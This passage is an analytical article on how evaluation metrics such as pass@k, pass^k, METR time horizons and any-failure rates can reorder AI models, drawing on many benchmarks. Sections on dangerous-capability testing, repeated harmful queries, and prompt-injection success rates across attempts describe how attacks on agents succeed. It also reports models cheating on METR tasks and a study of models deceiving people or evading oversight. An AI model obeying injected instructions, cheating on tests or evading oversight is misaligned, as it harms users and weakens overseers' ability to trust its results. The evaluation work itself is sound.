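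The pass@k curves need not cross if a successful, widely used strategy can also solve the hardest problems. Training then lowers the success rate on some other problems, but the hardest ones keep a reasonable chance of being solved, and the ranking at large k depends on them. It is unclear how reliably this prevents a crossing. Liu's main text reports no crossings in 400 simulated cases of this kind, while the appendix puts the share with a crossing at 15%.

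In Liu's model, a rule that no problem may get worse removes the crossing. If every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, the rule also removes the whole gain in pass@1, and this is the "price" in the paper's argument. According to the title, every gain has such a price, but the theorems show this only under their conditions, and training in this model can never produce a new strategy. A trained model that leads at every k, as AceReason did on programming, doesn't contradict the theorems. Nobody can list a real model's strategies to check the conditions directly. Liu suggests reporting the largest deficit at any k and the number of crossings, which testers can compute from ordinary test records.

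### Tests of dangerous capability

Suppose the tasks are harmful and a laboratory wants to know which of the two invented models would help a malicious user more. Pass@1 describes a user who gets one try, and pass@k describes a user who can try k times and recognise success. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to measure what a model could do rather than how useful it is in practice, and that potential is a large part of the concern when the capability is dangerous. Model A is more dangerous if the user has up to four tries, and Model B is more dangerous if the user has five or more.

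Recognising success matters as much as the number of tries. Someone who writes attack code can run it to see whether it works, but someone who asks for a fact often can't tell which answer is right. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studied factual questions. After reinforcement learning, a model's first or second answer was often as good as the best of 16 or 32 answers from the untrained version, though the gap had usually closed by 256 answers. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model, instead of checking whether any was right, hardly improved accuracy. The trained model's advantage at k = 1 is therefore the relevant figure for a user who can't check the answers.

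The provider can also limit k by banning users. Suppose that after each failed attempt, the provider notices and bans the user with probability d. With Model A, the user still succeeds on 60% of tasks, always at the first attempt. With Model B, the chance of succeeding before a ban is p/(p + d − pd), where p is 0.2. This is 71% if d is 10%, which makes B more dangerous, and 50% if d is 25%, which makes A more dangerous. The two are equally dangerous when d is one in six. A provider can't ban users from a model whose weights anyone can download, so a large k is the natural assumption for such models.

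Developers of downloadable models often publish the base model alongside the trained one. Measured crossings suggest that the base model can be more capable for a user willing to try many times, though only slightly on average. In Yang's clean test, the trained models with 1.5 billion parameters led by 8 to 11 points at k = 1 and trailed by 2 points at k = 128. The gap can be far larger on a single task, as with the problem that went from 14 successes to none, and a safety test may concern just a few tasks. These experiments used mathematics, code and visual puzzles, so applying their results to dangerous tasks is an inference.

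A laboratory that worries about what a model can do in thousands of attempts has to test it with thousands of attempts. Yang tried to predict the results at k = 4,096 from 256 responses per problem, but the best estimate had the wrong sign for two of the five trained models. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding at a task and a model with a 1-in-100,000 chance will both usually fail all 256 times. Over 4,096 attempts, the first has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 4% for the second.

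## Success required every time: pass^k and time horizons

Someone who asks an AI agent to change a flight booking can't throw away the failed attempts. (An agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as a booking system, instead of only writing text.) If the agent cancels the wrong flight, a later success with the same kind of request doesn't undo the damage. The relevant measure for this work is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, and p and E mean the same as in the formula for pass@k,

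pass^k = E[p^k].

Pass^k and pass@k are the same at k = 1, but for larger k they favour different models. At k = 2, pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × pass@1. If two models have the same single-attempt accuracy, the one with the higher pass@2 therefore has the lower pass^2, by the same margin. Pass@k favours models whose results vary between attempts, while pass^k favours consistent models, even if they consistently fail on some tasks.

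Suppose Agent E has an 80% chance of success on each task, while Agent F always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Attempts (k) | E succeeds at least once | E succeeds every time | F, on either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 41% | 70% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 17% | 70% |

E scores higher than F on pass@k at every k, but F overtakes E on pass^k at k = 2. F also has a practical advantage, because a company can find out which tasks F fails and give them to staff, whereas E could fail on any task.

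To estimate pass^k, a tester makes n attempts at each task, counts the c successes and averages C(c, k)/C(n, k) over tasks. For a task with 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, the estimate is 22%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

### Tests of agents

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for simulated customer service. The agent helps a customer, played by another language model, return goods or change flights under a company's rules. A program then checks whether the agent told the customer what they needed to know and left the company's database in the one correct state. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks at k = 1 but less than 25% at k = 8.

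An agent with a 61% chance on every task would have fallen further, to 2%, so GPT-4o must have done some tasks very reliably. The same holds for a newer model in *LOGIGEN* (2026), whose success on the retail tasks of a successor to τ-bench fell from 81.6% at k = 1 to 56.1% at k = 4. An 81.6% chance on every task would have given 44%.

Large drops are still common. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3. But models can keep their order even when all their scores drop. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on changes to live software products, Kimi-K3 led GPT-5.5 by 87.6% to 83.0% on pass@3 and by 58.8% to 57.6% on pass^3, though the second lead is so small that it could be chance.

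The best evidence that rankings change comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), in which 19 models attempted 467 tasks five times each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest pass@5, at 92.3%, but its score fell by a middling amount when it had to succeed every time, and *APIFlow-Bench* attributes its remaining gap to reliability. Its first place may not mean much, because allowing five tries hid nearly all of the differences in ability between models.

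The losses varied far more than chance would explain. Between pass^1 and pass^5, GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3 points, while the leading models lost 1.8 to 3.8. A small model like GPT-5.4-mini could match a leading one on a single attempt and trail it by more than 20 points when all five attempts must succeed.

Consistency also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents go ahead with an analysis when they should and stop when they shouldn't. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on tasks where it should go ahead, and Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks where it should stop. The mix of tasks could therefore affect which model looks more consistent.

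One way to separate consistency from ability is to divide pass^3 by pass@1, as *SEATauBench* (2026) does for agents working in Southeast Asian languages. This ratio isn't enough to rank models, because an agent that always succeeds on the same 10% of tasks and fails the rest gets a perfect 1, while an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task gets 0.81. *SEATauBench* also reports pass@1 for this or a similar reason, and a buyer needs both numbers.

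### Time horizons

Pass^k makes the requirement stricter by adding attempts. Evaluators can also keep one attempt, demand a higher success rate, and measure how hard tasks can get before the model falls below that rate. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known figure, the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

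METR has each model attempt a set of software tasks several times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the factor in brackets is 1/4. Suppose one model has a flat curve, with h = 8 hours and β = 0.5, and another has a steep one, with h = 4 hours and β = 1.

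| Required success rate | Flat model's horizon | Steep model's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 67% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 3 seconds | 2.4 minutes |

The flat model can do longer tasks than the steep model at a 50% success rate, but the steep model is the better choice for a user who needs 80%. As in the bell-curve model of detectors, two curves cross exactly once if their slopes differ and never if their slopes are the same, though the crossing can be at a success rate no user would ask for.

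A model's chance of success on individual tasks at its 80% horizon can be well above or below 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Over six attempts, it would therefore succeed every time on at least a third of these tasks. If it had a 50% chance on each task, it would do so on under 2% of them.

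The choice of success rate also affects comparisons with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed, which is where the two success curves cross. This length doubled every 1.9 months, and the 50% horizon every 6.8 months over the same period. When two curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in one moves the crossing a long way.

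### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In late 2025, METR's published figures for two leading models showed this kind of reversal. Times are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, January 2026 tasks | 80% horizon, original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | 27 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 (81 to 411) | not in the January re-estimate | 32 |

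(METR's first report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a slightly lower 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350.) The 50% and 80% figures imply slopes of about 0.58 for Opus and 0.82 for Codex-Max. The fitted curves cross at tasks of about 49 minutes, where both models succeed 74% of the time.

The reversal may not be real. At 80% success, Codex-Max led by five minutes, or 19%. METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat less when comparing models. It advised against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Opus's lead at 50% success is larger, but the two models' intervals overlap there too.

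METR's January 2026 re-estimate used a larger and corrected set of tasks and raised Opus's 50% horizon by 11%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty term that had made every curve slightly too flat and generally lowered the 80% horizons. The 80% horizons of 27 and 32 minutes predate both changes, so they are poor evidence of which model has the longer 80% horizon today.

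*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects figures from mid-2025 that show a similar swap. Grok 4 had the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate, with 110 minutes against 92 for o3, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record at 80%, with 20 minutes. GPT-5 then took the lead at both rates, with 137 and 25 minutes. The intervals around the 50% horizons of Grok 4 and o3 overlap almost entirely, so this case is no stronger than the previous one.

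### How well the slopes can be measured

The slope of the logistic curve depends heavily on a few failures at very easy tasks. The curve predicts near-certain success on short tasks, so when a model fails some of them, a flatter curve fits better. Flattening the curve shortens the 80% horizon and often lengthens the 50% horizon.

METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing its results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Two models that do equally well on hour-long tasks could therefore swap places at 80% because one of them fails some trivial tasks. Those failures matter to a user who needs reliability, but they aren't evidence that the model has trouble with 30-minute tasks.

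METR also tested several kinds of curve by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions. If the slopes were equal, each model's 80% horizon would be the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and no ranking could change between the two rates. The slopes may still differ, but the test suggests that METR's roughly 230 tasks are too few to measure the differences usefully, which weakens the evidence for any reversal that depends on them.

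The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizons of Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max lie around the upper end of this flat stretch, where a small difference in success can look like a large difference in horizon.

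### Current models

It is unclear whether today's leading models swap places between the 50% and 80% time horizons. A ranking at 50% can't settle this, because a 50% horizon doesn't show how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure.

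By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Deciding what counts as a success has also become harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the model's attempts to cheat. If some models cheat more than others, the scoring rule could change their order at any success rate.

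### Why nobody reports a 99% horizon

METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. The result would also depend more on the choice of curve. In the invented example, raising the flat model's β from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens its 80% horizon from 30 to 48 minutes, a factor of 1.6. Its 99% horizon rises from 3 seconds to 14, a factor of almost 5.

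Broken tasks set a harder limit. Suppose 2% of tasks at every length have a faulty answer key, so that even a correct solution fails. A perfect model would score only 98% even on the shortest tasks, so it would have no measured 99% horizon. The same fault would shorten the steep model's measured 80% horizon only from 60 minutes to 54.

Faults on this scale are realistic. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failures from one run of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and traced four of them, equal to 3.5% of the tasks, to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. They fixed those four, but other researchers published further corrections to the retail and airline tasks in 2026. In its January revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

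Errors in the human times matter less for rankings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but in the same direction for every model. Random errors in individual task times are more of a problem at high success rates, because when a model fails a hard task that METR wrongly lists as short, it looks like a failure on an easy one. METR estimates that correcting for this noise might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but can't rule out anything from 0% to 50%.

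Even with perfect tasks, some models might not have a 99% horizon. Models occasionally fail at trivial work, so one of METR's alternative curves limits success to 99.5% however short the task is. If a model's true limit is 98%, it can't reach 99% on tasks of any length. METR expects the best models' horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at 50% and 80%, since those two trends are similar. The order of the models at 99% could still be quite different.

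## Rare failures over many uses

When testers repeat a query to see whether a model ever responds unsafely, the any-failure rate follows the same formula as pass@k:

any-failure rate at k = 1 − E[(1 − q)^k],

where q is the chance that one response to a query is unsafe and E is now the average over queries. As with the even and patchy models, a large k favours the model that can fail on the fewest queries.

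Suppose Model G always fails on 1% of queries and never fails on the rest, while Model H has a 0.2% chance of failing on each query.

| Responses per query (k) | G's any-failure rate | H's any-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1% | just under 1% |
| 6 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 86% |

With one response per query, H looks five times safer than G, failing 0.2% of the time compared with 1%. With six or more responses, H has the higher any-failure rate. While failures are rare, H's any-failure rate grows almost in proportion to the number of responses, k, so it reaches G's 1% after about 1% ÷ 0.2% = 5 responses.

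H still gives fewer unsafe responses in total at every k. If users send 1,000 different queries 100 times each, G gives 1,000 unsafe responses, all of them to the same 10 queries. H gives about 200, spread over about 180 queries.

The total number of unsafe responses is the better measure when each one causes separate harm, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one patient after another. Incident budgets, which cap the number of harmful events, also use a total. The any-failure rate is better when a single unsafe response causes most of the damage. Someone who obtains instructions for a weapon can pass them on, so it hardly matters whether the model would have given them out once or a hundred times.

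### Ten thousand responses to the same query

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured any-failure rates at a much larger k than most safety tests use. They sent 313 openly harmful queries, without jailbreaks, to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. For each query they took one greedy response, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and then drew 10,000 responses at random. Another language model graded all the responses.

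| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on the greedy test, with five failures each. Under random sampling, Qwen at first failed on more queries, but the order reversed after about 1,000 responses per query. In a smaller test with 100 responses to each of 100 queries, Qwen failed on 17 and Llama on 11. After 10,000 responses per query, Llama had failed on about 32 more of the 313 queries. There must therefore be many queries on which Llama fails perhaps once in several thousand responses, and a test with 100 responses per query would miss most of them.

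The six-query difference at 100 responses could easily be chance, but the difference at 10,000 is too large for that. The other nine pairs of models rank the same way on one greedy response as on 10,000 random ones. Testing one greedy response would therefore have put most of these models in the right order, but it would have badly understated how many queries each could fail on. Olmo, the safest of the five, failed on one query with the greedy response and on 56 with 10,000 random ones.

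Grading errors matter far more at this k than in an ordinary test. If the grader wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 safe responses as harmful, about 63% of the queries that a model always handled safely would still show a failure. Olmo's low figure limits how often the grader can have made this mistake on Olmo's responses, to about 1 in 50,000 if the errors were evenly spread. But the grader could make more mistakes on another model's style of refusal, which could explain part of the difference between Llama and Qwen. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders are fallible.

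### Estimating very small rates

The direct test took more than three million responses per model. Angell and colleagues propose a cheaper method based on importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the chance of rare events:

1. Make an altered, unsafe version of the model that gives harmful responses much more often.
2. Draw responses from the unsafe version and grade them.
3. Give each harmful response a weight, which is its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Give each safe response a weight of 0.
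4. Average the weights. The result estimates the real model's chance of a harmful response.

Suppose the unsafe version responds harmfully half the time, and each of those responses is 5,000 times less probable from the real model. The real model's estimated rate of harmful responses is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the unsafe version contains about 250 harmful ones to average over, while a sample of the same size from the real model would contain none 95% of the time.

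The estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the real model can. It becomes noisy if the unsafe version differs too much from the real model, because a few responses with very large weights dominate the average. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the queries to find a version that was unsafe enough without being too different.

The estimates generally agreed with the direct measurements while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on most commercial models.

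The researchers could check the method only against rates measurable with 10,000 responses. Even if none of those responses is harmful, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. Some estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. A ranking of models over billions of uses would depend on such estimates, which nobody can confirm by direct sampling.

### New wordings and new queries

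Users who ask for the same thing rarely use the same words. Angell and colleagues used a language model to reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to bypass the models' refusals. On one query, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. The next table shows how many of 100 queries produced at least one harmful response in 100.

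| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

The order stays the same, but every model does far worse. The researchers picked the worst rewording separately for each query and model, so a typical user's rewording would raise the rate less.

They also used rates from test queries to forecast the risk from new ones. Let F(τ) be the share of test queries on which the chance of a harmful response is τ or lower. If new queries resemble the test queries, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

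1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 99.9% of test queries each have a 10% or lower chance of producing a harmful response, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new queries will include at least one whose chance is above 10%. This forecast is about the highest chance for any single query, not the chance that someone will receive a harmful response.

The model with the lower F(τ) has the higher risk at every n, so changing n cannot reverse the order of two models on this measure. The order can change with τ, because one model may have more queries with a failure chance above 1% while the other has more with a failure chance above 50%. The evaluator therefore has to decide which level matters before ranking them.

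Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewordings, and the forecast closely matched the results on the other 70%. They appear to have divided the rewordings at random, which would put versions of most queries in both groups. The forecast might do worse on topics the queries didn't cover.

### Three responses or a hundred

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared an ordinary safety test with a longer one. Both tests used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, with 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of risk. The ordinary test took three responses per prompt at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. The longer test took 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

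On the short test, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 and Gemma 0.978, where 1 is best. With 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. The near-tie became a large difference, but the order stayed the same. It also stayed the same under three definitions of failure:

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS | Gemma | Gemma's rate ÷ GPT-OSS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
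| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Broadwater attributes the larger difference to repeated sampling, but repetition alone can't explain it. These percentages measure the failure rate per response, and extra responses don't change its expected value, though they do raise the share of prompts with at least one failure. The short test gives half a point for a response that does no harm but doesn't clearly refuse. Scored that way, the 100-response results are about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. Both are well below the short test's scores for the same prompts and temperature, by more than chance would explain, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

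Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a companion paper, reports "systematic re-ranking" of the same four models as the number of responses grows. It gives no table of ranks, so readers can't check which models changed places or by how much. Three responses per prompt were enough to show failure rates of 7% to 11% for three models and about 32% for the fourth. Together, the two papers are good evidence that benchmark scores can hide large differences in failure rates, but weak evidence that sampling more responses reverses the models' ranking.

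### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Anthropic publishes any-failure rates for agents that face prompt injections hidden in web pages, emails or files. An attempt succeeds if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Each of an attacker's k attempts may use a different attack rather than repeat the same text. The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark for these rates from attacks submitted to a public competition.

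Anthropic reported these results with the release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026:

| Model | Attacker succeeds in 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The order held. It held again when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and used a larger version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios instead of 28:

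| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Opus 5's rates at least doubled between the two versions, so a buyer can't compare one model's rate from July with another's from the later test, even at the same number of attempts.

An older benchmark allowed attackers up to 100 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rival models did worse, with rates as high as 92%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 later gave Opus 4.5 a rate of 16.5% at 100 attempts. By then Gray Swan had corrected errors in the grading, and Anthropic was reporting only attacks hidden in outside content.

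### Pairs that change places

A few rankings reverse in Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker, which makes 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows the clearest reversals between models. Probes are extra filters that check for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

| Test | Model | Success rate per attempt | Scenarios with any success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, no safeguards | Sonnet 4.5 | 19.0% | 13 of 14 |
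| | Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 12 of 14 |
| | Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 12 of 14 |
| Coding, with probes | Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, with probes | Opus 4.8 | 3.75% | 9 of 14 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 3.82% | 7 of 14 |

In the first test, Sonnet 4.5 resisted single attempts much better than Opus 4.5 but gave way in one more scenario than Opus 4.5 over 200 attempts. This is the most substantial reversal because the difference per attempt is so large, but it depends on a single scenario, and the two models tied at 10 of 14 with safeguards on.

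The other two comparisons are weaker. In Anthropic's later coding test, Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5 on both measures. Attempts succeeded 0.39% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.09% against Sonnet 5, with successes in 11 and 5 of the 40 scenarios respectively. In the last pair, the per-attempt rates differ by about two successes in 2,800 attempts, so the models are effectively tied on that measure.

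The ranking also flipped between two settings of one model. Opus 4.8 can reason at length before it acts, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. In Anthropic's computer-use test without probes, attacks succeeded on 7.14% of attempts with thinking on and 6.21% with it off, but they succeeded in 7 of 14 scenarios with thinking on and 9 with it off. The same reversal appeared with probes on, though that test used the same scenarios, so it is not independent confirmation.

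The ranking of another pair, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, came close to reversing in a test of web-browsing agents without safeguards. Over ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5. But the number of scenarios where at least one attack succeeded was similar, at 9 for Sonnet 5 and 11 for Opus 5. In the scenarios where it failed at all, Opus 5 failed on about four attempts in ten, while Sonnet 5 usually failed only once. With more attempts, the number of scenarios with a successful attack would probably grow faster for Sonnet 5, which could reverse the order.

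### Attempts that depend on each other

The formula for the any-failure rate assumes that repeated attempts at the same query are independent. This is reasonable when a tester sends the same text repeatedly to an unchanged model with random sampling. Broadwater warns that the assumption may fail even then, because conditions on the provider's servers can affect many responses at once. If that happens, 100 responses carry less information than 100 independent ones would, and the usual error ranges are too narrow.

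The assumption that attempts are independent fails more seriously when the attempts are similar attacks. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The reported figures were 33.6% and 63%, so an attacker with 100 attempts was about as likely to succeed as one with 21 independent attempts.

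Part of this shortfall arises because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. The formula can account for that if testers know the success rate in each scenario, but it can't account for attacks that resemble each other. When one attack fails, a near-copy will probably fail too, so ten variations on one idea may together be only slightly more likely to succeed than one attempt.

Adaptive attackers have the opposite effect, because they learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on the first attempt, 2% on the second and so on up to 10% on the tenth. The chance of at least one success is then 43%, compared with about 10% if every attempt had a 1% chance. A single-attempt rate therefore can't predict the rate at 200 attempts, and two models that tie on the first attempt may have very different rates after 200.

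The kind of attempt can also reverse a ranking. On the benchmark of attacks collected from people, Fable 5.1 was safer than Opus 5 at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Against the automated attacker in coding tasks, Anthropic found the opposite:

| Model | Collected attacks, within 15 attempts | Automated attacker, per attempt | Automated attacker, scenarios with any success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
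| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

The difference per attempt is much larger than in most of the reversals that came from changing k, though the two tests also use different tasks. Gray Swan had trained the automated attacker against earlier Claude models, so it may work better on models with the same weaknesses. The older Opus 4.8 also answers in place of Fable 5.1 when certain other filters block a request, so some of the failures may be Opus 4.8's.

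Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, and each failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice them.

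## How often rankings flip, and how to tell a flip from noise

Some of the reversals above depend on a single scenario or a few harmless prompts, so chance could explain them. Studies that change a cut-off or scoring method for a whole group of models and count how many move in the ranking give a better idea of how common reversals are.

### Measuring how much a ranking changes

These studies compare rankings with two coefficients. Both equal 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

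- Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems that have the same order in both rankings, minus the share that have opposite orders.
- Spearman's ρ depends on how far each system moves. For n systems, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n), where d is the change in a system's rank.

If five separate pairs of neighbours swap places in a ranking of 11 systems, Spearman's ρ is still 0.95, while Kendall's τ is 0.82. So ρ can be high even when several closely ranked systems have changed order.

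### Three studies of stability

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,052 scenarios that gave them a chance to deceive people, cheat or evade oversight. Another model scored each response from 0 to 1 against a weighted checklist, and responses that scored above a cut-off counted as risky. The researchers tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.5, and the rank correlation (ρ) between the rankings at any two of them was above 0.95. With 11 models, that means no model moved more than two places between any two cut-offs.

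The two worst models did change places. Kumarage and colleagues write that Qwen3-235B had the highest rate of risky responses throughout, but their own figures put glm-4.7 higher at both ends of the range:

| Cut-off | glm-4.7 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.6% | 87.4% |
| 0.3 | 70.5% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 51.3% | 49.7% |

The gap is never much more than two points, and at a cut-off of 0.3 each rate has a 95% interval of about three points either way, so both reversals could be noise. The stability of the other ranks is unsurprising, because the models' rates at 0.3 ran from 14% to 73%, and models that far apart rarely change places.

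Two other studies changed the judge or the benchmark and kept the tolerated error rate the same. They show how much rankings move for other reasons, but not how often changing that rate reverses a ranking.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge model grade six models' answers to 400 harmful requests, using 12 differently worded sets of grading instructions. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. The rankings changed much less. The average τ between two wordings was 0.89, which means that fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order on average. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under all 12 wordings.

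Zhang also redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times and counted how often a pair of models changed order between at least two wordings. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 84% of the redraws, and GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 in 56%. But in the original data GPT-4.1 never had a higher rate than Kimi, though they tied under one wording. Twelve wordings make 66 pairs of wordings to compare, so two models with similar rates will often seem to reverse by chance.

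In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on the prompts of five harm benchmarks and scored the answers to each set of prompts with all five benchmarks' methods. For one set of prompts, the share of answers counted as unsafe ranged from about 12% to 97%, depending on the scoring method. They left the method that produced the 97% figure out of their rankings because it hardly distinguished between models.

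Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models in every remaining combination, and two models with their refusals deliberately removed stayed among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle were much less stable, and one model adapted for finance spanned nine of the 13 positions. A buyer could use any of these combinations to choose between Gemma-2 and a model without refusals, but the choice between two middling models could depend on the combination used.

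Rankings of a few similar models can be even less stable. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small models on XSTest, which measures needless refusals, under 48 combinations of prompt template, randomness, worked examples and scoring. All six possible rankings occurred. For each pair of models, the paper counts the settings at which each one is ahead. If both counts are above zero, the pair's order flips between some settings. A tester could do the same across a set of FPRs, but the counts would include even tiny differences that may be noise.

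The number of models also limits what such studies can establish. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how well a model's safety position carries over to other benchmarks and other scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. With only five models, the data are consistent with both no carry-over and a great deal of it.

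### Showing that a failure rate is low

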